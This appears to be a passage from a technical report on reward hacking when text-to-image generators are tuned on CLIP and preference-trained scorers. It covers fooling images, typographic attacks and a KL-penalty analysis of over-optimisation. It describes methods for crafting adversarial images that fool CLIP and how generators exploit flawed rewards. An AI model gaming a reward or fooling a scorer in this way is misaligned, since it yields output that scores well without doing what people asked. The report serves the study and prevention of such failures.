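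The search used three methods. The first started from a random image and followed CLIP's gradient for 1,000 steps, with every pixel free to change. The second did the same from an existing picture, but no pixel value could change by more than 15 on a scale from 0 to 255. In the third, an evolutionary algorithm proposed inputs to Stable Diffusion's image decoder and used CLIP's scores for the resulting images to choose its next proposals. This method needs neither gradients nor access to CLIP's weights, but it is slow. In the first test, it ran for 18,000 rounds of about 31 images each, or roughly 560,000 images.

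That test used the titles and artists of ten famous artworks, such as the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. A second test used class names from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each search method, the researchers made one image to match 25 randomly chosen classes and compared it with the real photographs of those classes.

| Image | Cosine with artwork titles | Real ImageNet photos outscored |
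|---|---|---|
| Real artwork, with its own title | 0.27–0.33 | – |
| Random noise | 0.12–0.18 | – |
| Fooling image, free pixels | 0.54–0.55 | 99.92% |
| Fooling image, edited picture | 0.45–0.49 | 99.76% |
| Fooling image, no gradient | 0.32–0.38 | 97.92% |

The free-pixel image looks much like noise to a person, but it scored about 0.54 with all ten titles. The real artworks averaged 0.29 with their own titles. In the ImageNet test, a single free-pixel image outscored all but one of 1,250 real photographs. The edited picture remains recognisable, with unnatural patterns on top. The search without gradients gave the weakest results, but its images still outscored most of the real ones.

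The images also scored high with texts outside the search. For each of the other 975 classes, the free-pixel image made for 25 classes outscored 87% of the photographs on average. One likely reason is that related texts have similar vectors. An image made to match half of the terms under "dog", for example, scored only slightly lower on most of the other half. But the effect is not equally strong for every text. The free-pixel image for the artworks scored 0.24 with "Random noise image", while actual noise scored 0.28.

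The edited pictures also scored well above real photographs on the newer encoders BLIP and SigLIP, so SigLIP's different training loss did not prevent the attack. A version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder was somewhat more resistant, scoring the edited pictures only as high as real photographs.

Freiberger and colleagues argue that the modality gap makes the attack possible because images that resemble real photographs cannot get much closer to the text region, while other images can. Their edited picture looks much like the original, yet the two image vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.29. Shifting the image and text vectors closer together also weakened the attack. But the gap cannot fully explain fooling images, because Nguyen and colleagues produced them in 2015 for ordinary image classifiers, which have no text encoder.

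An image like this would be a very effective exploit for a generator, which could earn a high reward for many different prompts without its output depending on them. The captioning models that ended captions for different pictures with "motion stance ear stance" came close to this in text. But the CLIPMasterPrints study optimised individual images, not a generator's weights, so it shows only that the encoder can be fooled.

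### Written words in place of the object

CLIP can also respond to an object's written name as if the object were present. As *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts, Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that a handwritten label on an object makes CLIP classify the object as the thing named on the label. Researchers call this a typographic attack. It probably works because CLIP learned from web pictures and their captions, and the words in a picture often appear in its caption too.

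Typographic attacks reduced accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models in the SCAM benchmark, according to *Not What You Asked For*. Digitally added words reduced accuracy about as much as real handwriting, which matters for image generators because they can only produce pictures of writing. The same paper traces the effect to particular attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder, which pass information about written words into the final image vector. The effect persists in larger models, and research into better ways to suppress it continued in November 2026 with *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*.

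At least one generator has learned this trick during training. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced DDPO, trained a generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. The generator learned to write something that LLaVA read as the number, instead of drawing that many animals. LLaVA, which supplied the reward, is a chat model that uses CLIP's image encoder, so the reward was not a raw CLIP score. This shows that reinforcement learning can find the exploit, but not that a raw CLIP reward leads to it.

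*GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes a related failure. As training went on, text filled more and more of the images, until they lost their variety and no longer matched the rest of the prompt. The reward evidently favoured correctly written text, so the generator was overdoing something it was supposed to do, whereas in the DDPO case nobody had asked for text.

Results from raw CLIP training show no sign of this exploit so far. When Lin and colleagues rewarded only CLIPScore, the accuracy of text in the images fell. It might have risen if the generator had been learning to spell out its prompts. But this kind of test checks only for words that a prompt asks for, so it could miss a generator that adds labels of its own, and a misspelt label might still raise the CLIP score. A better check would be to generate images from prompts that don't ask for any writing, before and after training, and use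 a text-reading program to count how often words from the prompt appear.

### The right objects in the wrong arrangement

An image can also show all the objects the prompt names but leave out the relation between them. CLIP is poor at judging relations, so for the prompt "a horse eating grass", an image of a horse standing beside grass can score about as well as one of a horse eating it. A generator can benefit from this without producing any unusual pattern, by drawing an ordinary picture that omits the relation, which is hard to get right.

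The best evidence that this happens in training comes from Kim and colleagues' sample pictures, in which generators tuned on raw CLIP and other scorers sometimes failed to show the relation in the prompt. But the pictures do not show whether training caused this fault or failed to correct it. If CLIP gives both horses the same score, the reward does not depend on the relation. The image gets worse only if another change raises the score and also disrupts the relation, such as making the horse larger and moving its head away from the grass.

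Typical backgrounds may work similarly. Surfboards often appear in photographs with waves, so adding waves could raise the score for "a man repairing a surfboard" even if he isn't repairing anything. This is an inference from how CLIP learns, not an experimental result. One could test it by placing the same man and surfboard in front of different backgrounds and comparing the scores, then checking whether training a generator with CLIP as the reward makes it add waves more often.

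### Texture and small details

The CLIPMasterPrints study shows that laying a pattern over an ordinary picture can raise its score a lot. The pattern was visible, though, and the attack worked poorly when Freiberger and colleagues limited the changes to 10 or less on the 0–255 scale. The information was also spread across the whole fooling image, and blurring any one patch lowered the score by 0.1 to 0.2. A fainter pattern might be enough for a generator, because it needs to match only one prompt at a time, while the study's images had to match many texts at once.

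The closest example involving training on the raw score comes from image editing. In *FASTER*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to edit one photograph at a time. The network changes the compressed version of the photo that Stable Diffusion 3 uses, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. For edits to faces, the reward was the cosine similarity from CLIP ViT-L/14. In one example, the request was to add sunglasses. Training raised the score from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared.

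The researchers then added a second signal from Stable Diffusion 3. They compared how the generator would remove noise from the picture when given a description of the requested result and when given a description of the original, then moved the picture in the direction of the difference. This produced visible sunglasses, but CLIP scored the edit only 0.271, which was 0.085 lower than the failed edit.

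This is a single example, and it is unclear what raised the score. Zhou and colleagues' wider results suggest that some of the score gains reflected better edits. Across 300 face edits, their method averaged a CLIP score of 0.354, while the six competing methods averaged between 0.209 and 0.265. It also had the best ImageReward score of the seven, but the second-lowest HPSv2 score. The network was trained on raw CLIP, but it edits a single photo and can't produce new pictures from prompts.

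Full generators trained on other rewards have produced unwanted textures. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a generator trained with Flow-GRPO on a combination of PickScore and a multimodal judge. Grid-like patterns eventually appeared in its images, then faded and returned as training continued. *GRPO-Guard* reports horizontal and vertical stripes in images from a generator trained with DanceGRPO.

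These patterns may not have raised the reward. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization* suggests that its combined reward did penalise the grids, but only weakly, since they kept disappearing again. It attributes a related drift in style to Flow-GRPO's noisy updates, which change the generator at random until it reaches a given reward. Unlike an exploit, which persists because it raises the reward, random damage of this kind persists only because the reward does too little to remove it.

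*AsyncDiff* (2025) found that some image scorers give higher scores to images with more local detail but respond little to faint noise and subtle high-frequency artefacts. A generator could therefore raise its score by adding detail and lose almost nothing if the detail came with noise. Hong and colleagues found that rewards for beauty, human preference and image-text alignment also failed to stop generators from producing larger, structural flaws. These flaws had little effect on the rewards, even though a person would notice them.

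Evidence also suggests that some gains in score come from exploiting very small changes. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) trained generators on HPSv2.1, which raised that score while other scores and the images themselves got worse. Smoothing the reward, so that slight changes to the image or to the scorer's weights affected it less, reduced the problem. HPSv2.1 is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so plain CLIP may have the same weakness, but the experiment did not test this.

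### What a generator can reach

A search over pixels can produce any image, but a generator mostly produces images that resemble its training pictures, so the strangest fooling images are hard to reach with a generator. When Freiberger and colleagues searched through Stable Diffusion's decoder, their image scored about 0.33 with most of the artwork titles, compared with 0.54 when they searched over pixels directly. The decoder probably explains part of the difference, but the decoder search also didn't use gradients. A complete generator is even more restricted, because the decoder alone can turn unusual inputs into images that the complete generator would almost never make.

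Reinforcement learning adds another obstacle because it can reinforce only what the generator produces. In experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Liang and colleagues generated 3,840 images in each of 300 rounds, about 1.15 million in total. If the chance of a certain pattern appearing in any one image stayed at one in a billion, the chance of it appearing at least once in all those images would be about 0.1%.

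But the chance can rise during training if even a faint version of the pattern raises the score. Training then makes faint versions more common, followed by gradually stronger ones. Textures on an ordinary picture could develop this way. Noise-like fooling images are less likely to, because random noise scores well below a reasonable picture, so a generator moving gradually from pictures to noise would probably lose reward before it gained any. Methods that use CLIP's gradient don't depend on a pattern appearing by chance, so they may find textures sooner.

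After training on CLIP alone, Liang and colleagues' generators had average scores of at most 0.343, far below the free-pixel image's 0.54. This suggests that they had not learned to produce CLIPMasterPrints routinely. The comparison is rough because the prompts and possibly the CLIP versions differ, and an average can hide a few extreme images.

A normal score does not rule out the other exploits. Street signs, labels and horses beside grass are common in ordinary pictures, so a generator can produce them without moving far from what it has learned. Generators have also become better at writing, which makes exploits that use written words easier to produce. When Chen and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with ordinary training, the accuracy of text in its images rose from 0.129 to 0.893, although text accuracy was part of the reward for only the last 60 of 180 steps.

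## Does exploitation come from the reward or from optimising too hard?

Exploitation comes from both the reward and the optimisation. Errors in the reward let some images score higher than they should, and the strength of optimisation determines whether the generator produces them. Researchers disagree partly because they use "reward hacking" to mean both images that score well without showing the right thing and images that are nearly all the same.

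### Two positions and two meanings

Clark and colleagues got near-identical images when they trained on a visual-appeal scorer, and they regard this as reward hacking. They wrote that the hacking "points to deficiencies in existing rewards" and see fast tuning methods as a way to find those deficiencies so that developers can fix them.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, reject this explanation. They prove that collapse onto a few outputs follows from maximising expected reward, whatever the reward is. For a single prompt, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the generator produces image $x$, and $r(x)$ the reward for that image. The expected reward is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the highest reward:

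$$\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)\le\max_x r(x)$$

A generator's average score equals the maximum only if it never produces an image that scores below the maximum. Suppose three images score 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32. A generator that makes each equally often averages 0.31, while one that always makes the third averages 0.32. The generator with the highest average score therefore makes the same image every time, unless several images tie for the top score, in which case any mixture of them does equally well.

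The proof explains why one of Clark and colleagues' remedies failed. They randomly switched off up to 95% of the scorer's units during training, but the images still became alike. Jena and colleagues point out that averaging over these random choices gives another fixed reward, with its own top-scoring image.

However, Jena and colleagues' proof predicts a lack of variety with a perfect reward as well as a flawed one. For the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", a perfect reward would lead to the same excellent picture every time, while a flawed one could lead to a picture with no raccoon. Whether the content is wrong depends on the reward, as Clark and colleagues say, because the reward determines which image scores highest.

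The reward could also be to blame for the lack of variety, because a score for single images can't measure it. The proof doesn't cover rewards that score a whole set of images. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) used such a reward to tune Stable Diffusion 2. The reward was highest when four skin-tone categories were equally common among 16 images for the same prompt. On the paper's measure of imbalance, where zero means equal shares, the untuned generator scored 0.567. Training on ImageReward alone raised this to 0.659, and training on the set-level reward lowered it to 0.479.

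Such a reward protects only the kind of variety it measures. Clark and colleagues tried a more general one, based on how much the images in a batch differed from each other. The images became more varied, but they could also become overly stylised, and their aesthetic score fell.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports Jena and colleagues' view that the objective causes the collapse. Its remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, which leads the model to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. But this would not correct a wrong ranking. A fooling image scoring 0.54 would still be 1.8 times as common as a real match scoring 0.30.

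### The best generator under a KL penalty

Many tuning methods subtract a KL penalty from the average reward, so they maximise $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ instead of the reward alone.

The best generator weights each output by its reference probability times $e^{r(x)/\beta}$:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

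Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into $J$ cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$$

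The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so no other generator does as well. Physicists call the form of $\pi^*$ the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) describes how researchers in control theory, and later those tuning language models, rediscovered it.

Dividing the weights of two images $a$ and $b$ shows how the penalty works:

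$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the generator stays close to the reference model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it produces only the top-scoring images, which is the collapse in Jena and colleagues' proof. At any value in between, the generator can still produce every image it could before tuning, and images with equal scores keep their original proportions. But CLIP rarely gives two images exactly the same score, and at a low enough $\beta$, even a meaningless difference will make one of two equally good images much more common than the other.

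Only differences between scores matter, so an error that lowers every score by the same amount is harmless. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses the true reward, with the same KL penalty, to measure the loss from using a proxy. This loss is $\beta$ times the divergence between the best generator for the proxy and the best generator for the true reward, so it is zero if the two generators are the same.

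### Why training can succeed early and fail late

The following example is illustrative. Suppose nearly all of the reference model's images are ordinary ones that score 0.30. Fooling images have a total probability of one in $10^{12}$ and score 0.54, about what the free-pixel CLIPMasterPrint scored, which gives them an advantage of 0.24. They become as common as ordinary images when

$$10^{-12}\,e^{0.24/\beta}=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\beta=\frac{0.24}{12\ln 10}\approx 0.0087$$

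The table shows the effect of weakening the penalty. The middle column compares two ordinary images that were equally likely before tuning and whose scores differ by 0.02. It gives the higher-scoring image's probability after tuning divided by the other's.

| $\beta$ | Effect of a 0.02 lead | Share of fooling images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 times as likely | 1 in 8 billion |
| 0.02 | 2.7 times | 1 in 6 million |
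| 0.012 | 5.3 times | 1 in 2,100 |
| 0.01 | 7.4 times | 2.6% |
| 0.0087 | 10 times | 49% |
| 0.008 | 12 times | 91% |

At a $\beta$ of 0.02, tuning already favours the better-scoring ordinary images, and a developer who looked through thousands of outputs would probably never see a fooling image. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.008 raises the share of fooling images from 3% to 91%. The change is sudden because the score advantage is in an exponent. An advantage of 0.24 is twelve times an advantage of 0.02, so its effect is the twelfth power of the number in the middle column.

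The rarity of fooling images offers limited protection. If they were a million times rarer, the crossover would fall only from 0.0087 to 0.0058. Halving their score advantage instead would lower it to 0.0043.

The example describes where training would end at a given $\beta$, not the path it takes. A run with a weak penalty starts at the reference model and moves away from it, so its early checkpoints may resemble the upper rows of the table. It may never reach the lower rows, because reinforcement learning can't reinforce an image that the generator never produces. The values of $\beta$ assume that the reward is the plain cosine. With CLIPScore the crossover would be at about 0.022, and GRPO's rescaled advantages would also change it.

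Exploitation in the example requires both a flawed score and strong optimisation. Without the score advantage, fooling images would stay rare at every $\beta$, and with a strong enough penalty the advantage would do almost no harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly attributes reward hacking to the information lost when a complex goal becomes a simple score, combined with strong optimisation of that score. It adds a third cause, that the scorer and the model adapt to each other during training. This does not apply to a raw embedding reward, because the scorer stays fixed.

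### Best-of-n selection as mild pressure

Selecting the best of $n$ images also favours high scores, but it can move the output only a limited distance from the reference model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)}\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $\pi^{(n)}$ is the distribution of the selected images. To see where the formula comes from, let $u$ be the share of the reference model's images that score lower than a given image. If there are no ties, selection multiplies that image's probability by $nu^{n-1}$, and the average logarithm of this factor over the selected images is the right-hand side.

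The bound is 1.84 for the best of 16 and 4.55 for the best of 256. In the example above, the generator that makes equal numbers of fooling and ordinary images has a divergence of about 13.1. To have an even chance of selecting a fooling image, a developer would need to generate roughly 690 billion images for one prompt.

The bound gives little protection against errors that are already common in the generator's output, such as the lack of realism in some images that Kim and colleagues selected with CLIP. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) found similar exploitation when different scorers each selected the best of 195 images. On prompts that combine objects and attributes, exploitation was lowest with ImageReward and the multimodal judge LLaVA-OneVision. Every scorer chose from the same number of candidates, so the difference probably comes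 from the scorers themselves.

### Does using the scorer's gradient make exploitation worse?

Zhang and colleagues suggested that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning because both follow the scorer's gradient. They tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with each method, using the same 1.5 million prompts, until the reward levelled off. Human raters then compared the results on 400 prompts. The ranks in the table are out of five methods, two of which are not shown.

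| Method | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4th |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3rd |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1st |

The most useful comparison is between DRaFT and reinforcement learning, because both ended with almost the same ImageReward score. Reinforcement learning raised the aesthetic score while DRaFT lowered it, and people preferred the images from reinforcement learning. ReFL's images scored much higher on ImageReward but ranked below both. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, the images from ReFL and DRaFT have excessive detail and fine-grained noise.

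This supports their hypothesis but does not isolate the effect of the gradient, because their reinforcement learning method also kept training the generator on ordinary captioned images to prevent overoptimisation. This extra training could account for some or all of the method's advantage over DRaFT.

Gradients might do more harm because the pixel changes that raise the score fastest may not be ones a person would consider an improvement. The smoothed reward in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* fits this explanation. It reduced reward hacking on three generators without retraining the scorer, although most of the evidence comes from other automatic scorers.

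Reinforcement learning can also exploit a reward without using its gradient. Hong and colleagues observed flawed images from such training, and Lin and colleagues found damage in their CLIPScore-only runs.

It is easier to support the claim that gradient methods exploit a scorer faster, but this depends on how one measures speed. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, DRaFT raised an aesthetic score over 200 times faster than DDPO. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, DRaFT took about 4,000 training steps to level off, compared with 1,000 for reinforcement learning, but finished in 8.4 hours instead of 12.1. Reaching a high score sooner doesn't mean the images are worse at that score. A fairer test would stop both methods at the same score and the same distance from the reference model, then ask people to compare the images.

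*Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes exploitation instead to using the same reward signal at every denoising step. If that is right, how a method distributes the reward across the steps may matter as well as whether it uses the gradient.

### Different limits for different prompts

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, propose two causes of reward hacking. The first is that training usually aims for the same target score on every prompt, although the highest score a good image can reach varies between prompts. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of scores differed clearly between prompts. They call an image hacked if at least one of its rewards is higher than any acceptable image for that prompt can reach, but people would rate it below the worst acceptable image.

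Their argument concerns a loss of the form $C-R(x)$, where $R(x)$ is the total reward and $C$ is the same target for every prompt. But changing $C$ does not change the gradient, so the value of $C$ can't cause hacking. The problem is that the loss keeps falling as the score rises, even after an image has reached the limit for its prompt. This is a form of optimising too hard, and some prompts reach that point before others.

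The second proposed cause is a weak scorer. In the researchers' tests, CLIP predicted 60.3% of human preferences and HPS 72.9%. Two scorers from their earlier work, ICT and HP, predicted 87.6% and 88.5%. They then tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP alone, using CLIP's gradient. The table shows how each score changed from its starting value.

| Training steps | CLIP | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
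| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

By step 200, CLIP had gained 3.4% and the two human-preference scores, HPS and HP, had barely changed. Between steps 300 and 400, CLIP gained less than one percentage point while the drop in HP more than quadrupled. This fits the pattern of early success and late failure, although no human ratings accompany these scores.

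Stopping training at a better point avoided most of this damage. On a standard set of test prompts, the best saved version of the generator trained only on CLIP had a CLIP score of 0.355, up from 0.337. Its HPS score also rose slightly, and its HP, PickScore and aesthetic scores hardly changed.

Accuracy on human preferences did not predict which scorer would fail first. When Ba and colleagues trained on all four scorers together, they had GPT-4o check the images every 100 steps and remove any scorer that seemed to be causing damage. It removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP, which was less accurate, at step 600. This was a single run, and removing HPS may have changed how CLIP behaved afterwards. Overtraining on the more accurate scorers also damaged the images. HP led to unnatural edges and oversaturated colours, and ICT led to images that lacked depth.

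## Do preference-trained scorers and multimodal judges resist exploitation better?

Scorers trained on human choices seem to resist exploitation better than raw CLIP, but generators have still learned to exploit them. In a direct comparison on one generator, training collapsed with raw CLIP as the reward but not with three preference-trained scorers. Multimodal judges can check details that an embedding score misses, but they need more than a hundred times the computation per image, and generators have exploited them too.

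### How human choices change the score

PickScore and HPS are fine-tuned from CLIP, and ImageReward from BLIP, which combines image and text features inside the network before it produces a score. People compare two images made for the same prompt, and training adjusts the scorer until the chosen image scores higher. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, give the usual loss, which in this report's notation is

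$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x^+,q)-r(x^-,q)\big)\right]$$

where $r$ is the score, $q$ the prompt, $x^+$ the chosen image and $x^-$ the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability that people choose $x^+$. If the chosen image scores 2 points higher, that probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13.

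CLIP's original training mostly compares captions about different subjects. In preference training, both images are attempts at the same prompt, so the scorer has to learn finer differences, such as a missing object or a distorted hand, and this takes many labeled pairs. Kao and colleagues put the requirement at between 137,000 and 798,000 pairs for scorers such as HPSv2 and PickScore.

However, the loss is computed only on images that people have compared, so it does not directly constrain the scores of images unlike these. A generator can produce such images during training.

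### One generator, trained on CLIP and on human choices

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the ICT and HP scorers in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on several rewards for 3,000 iterations with DRaFT, passing gradients through the last three of eight denoising steps. The table shows results on GenEval, which was not part of any reward.

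| Reward | GenEval overall | Single object | Colours | Colours on the right objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| CLIP | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| ImageReward | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| HPSv2 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| PickScore | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| ICT | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

After training with CLIP as the reward, the generator drew a single requested object only 38% of the time. Training with ImageReward or HPSv2 did not cause this damage, but it barely improved GenEval scores. Training with PickScore made colours less accurate, and in the sample pictures it added detail but distorted the style.

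Ba and colleagues describe the CLIP run as a crash. Their tables don't include its final CLIP score, so the cause could be exploitation or unstable training. The length of the run probably also mattered. When some of the same researchers tuned this generator on CLIP again in 2026, stopping at a better point avoided most of the damage.

### Do these scorers penalise detail?

Ba and colleagues mainly criticize preference-trained scorers for giving lower scores to richly detailed images. To test this, they had a language model add style and detail to 800 short prompts, then generated images from both versions with six generators. For every generator, the images from the detailed prompts had lower average scores on CLIP, ImageReward, HPS and PickScore, but a higher average aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt.

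They explain the drop with an approximate formula for the CLIP score of image $v$ and text $t$:

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t)\approx\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}}$$

In the formula, $I(t)$ is the information in the text, $I(v;t)$ is the information shared by the image and text, and $I(v|t)$ is the information found only in the image. Suppose the text contains one unit of information and the image shows all of it. If the image also contains three units of extra detail, the formula gives $1/\sqrt{4}=0.5$. With eight extra units, it gives $1/\sqrt{9}\approx 0.33$, although the image still shows everything in the prompt. The formula is useful for intuition, but Ba and colleagues do not derive it from CLIP's training.

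Their other results suggest that training on human choices removes much of this bias. HPS scores fell by at most 0.003 on average. In a second test, they paired detailed images with images that people had preferred in an older collection. PickScore scored the detailed image higher in 75% of pairs, HPSv2 in 72%, ImageReward in 58% and CLIP in 53%. However, the detailed images also came from a newer generator, and the researchers assumed that people would prefer them.

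A lower score for added detail is sometimes correct. Someone who asks for a single green triangle in a minimalist style probably doesn't want an elaborate background.

### Broken shapes under four different rewards

Hong and colleagues studied images that contain the right objects but with the wrong shapes, a failure that a check for the objects can miss. They tuned two sizes of Janus-Pro, a multimodal model that generates images, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a mixture of the two, and ORM, a multimodal judge fine-tuned to assess prompt matching. They did not use raw CLIP as a reward.

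The HPS reward led to bright backgrounds, oversaturated colours and weaker matches to the prompts. With the smaller model, the measurements began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. The detector and judge rewards led to simple scenes centred on the requested object, with lower scores for beauty and human preference. The mixture was more stable, but its images still looked oversaturated.

Structural flaws appeared under all four rewards. Examples include bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues call this reward hacking, but some of the flaws may predate training.

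Going by GPT-4o's ratings, the same reward can apparently make a weak generator's images more realistic and a stronger generator's less realistic. With the 1-billion-parameter model, every reward raised realism above its starting value of 0.355. With the 7-billion-parameter model, HPS lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and the detector lowered it to 0.517, while the judge and the mixture raised it slightly.

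Hong and colleagues scored their 202 pairs of flawed and unflawed images to find out why the rewards did not prevent the flaws. Accuracy in the table counts a tie as half right.

| Scorer | Unflawed image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
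| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With only 202 pairs, HPS's 53% accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. ORM and UnifiedReward, both built on multimodal language models, were right about three-quarters of the time when they gave the two images different scores. But they often gave both images the same score, which provides no training signal.

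### Adding a reward for unflawed images

ArtifactReward, the best scorer in the table, is Hong and colleagues' own. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open multimodal model, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

The researchers used about 200 labelled images to improve the question and left the model's weights unchanged. A program collected images that the model misjudged when given the current question, had a language model analyse the errors and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that worked best. The final question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. If the 202 test pairs overlap with the images used to improve the question, 80% is an overestimate.

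They then repeated the training, adding ArtifactReward to each reward and to the four-part reward from an earlier method, T2I-R1. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Main reward | Realism without ArtifactReward | Realism with it | Aesthetics without ArtifactReward | Aesthetics with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.547 | – | 0.553 | – |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.582 |
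| Grounding DINO | 0.517 | 0.630 | 0.544 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.580 | 0.636 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.570 | 0.647 | 0.676 | 0.588 |
| T2I-R1 mixture | 0.593 | 0.645 | 0.673 | 0.600 |

Realism improved in all five settings, while aesthetics fell in four of them, most of all where HPS was part of the reward. Realism also improved in all five settings with the smaller model. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop in aesthetics to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, some of the aesthetic gain from HPS training came from exploiting HPS.

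GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL are both multimodal language models and may overlook the same flaws, so human ratings would be stronger evidence. Every run also combined ArtifactReward with another reward, so the results don't show what a generator would do if it were trained mainly on ArtifactReward, which still scored the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs.

### Newer scorers and more human votes

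Better scorers may delay exploitation. *HPSv3* compared generators trained with DanceGRPO on ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3, using the same settings for each. All four rewards improved the images, but HPSv3 led to less reward hacking than the others.

A scorer that is hacked less can still be hacked. Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 using Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty. One prompt described a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and the image still got a high HPSv3 score.

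On short prompts, their training with HPSv3 raised the generator's score on TIIF, a test of instruction following, from 65.3 to 68.8, but lowered its score on UniGenBench++, a similar test, from 61.0 to 58.8. Training with the older PickScore raised the TIIF score almost as much, to 68.3, and left the UniGenBench++ score unchanged.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) compared HPSv2 with UnifiedReward as rewards for FLUX. Under HPSv2, the images became severely oversaturated from about step 160, while the score kept rising. Under UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnatural dark style, but this happened later in training. The paper links HPSv2's earlier failure to the smaller differences between its scores within each group, which GRPO magnifies.

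Scaling up the reward model has not prevented exploitation either. The reward model in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* combines about 5 million human votes with a 27-billion-parameter multimodal model. Its developers also varied the colours of the training images and added noise, so that the score would depend less on low-level features. When they trained FLUX.2-dev on this reward alone, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. The same happened when they used PickScore as the reward.

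### Judges that answer questions about the image

VQAScore replaces the comparison of two vectors with a question. It asks a multimodal model whether the image shows what the prompt describes, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score:

$$s(x,q)=P(\text{yes}\mid x,\ \text{“Does this image show }q\text{?”})$$

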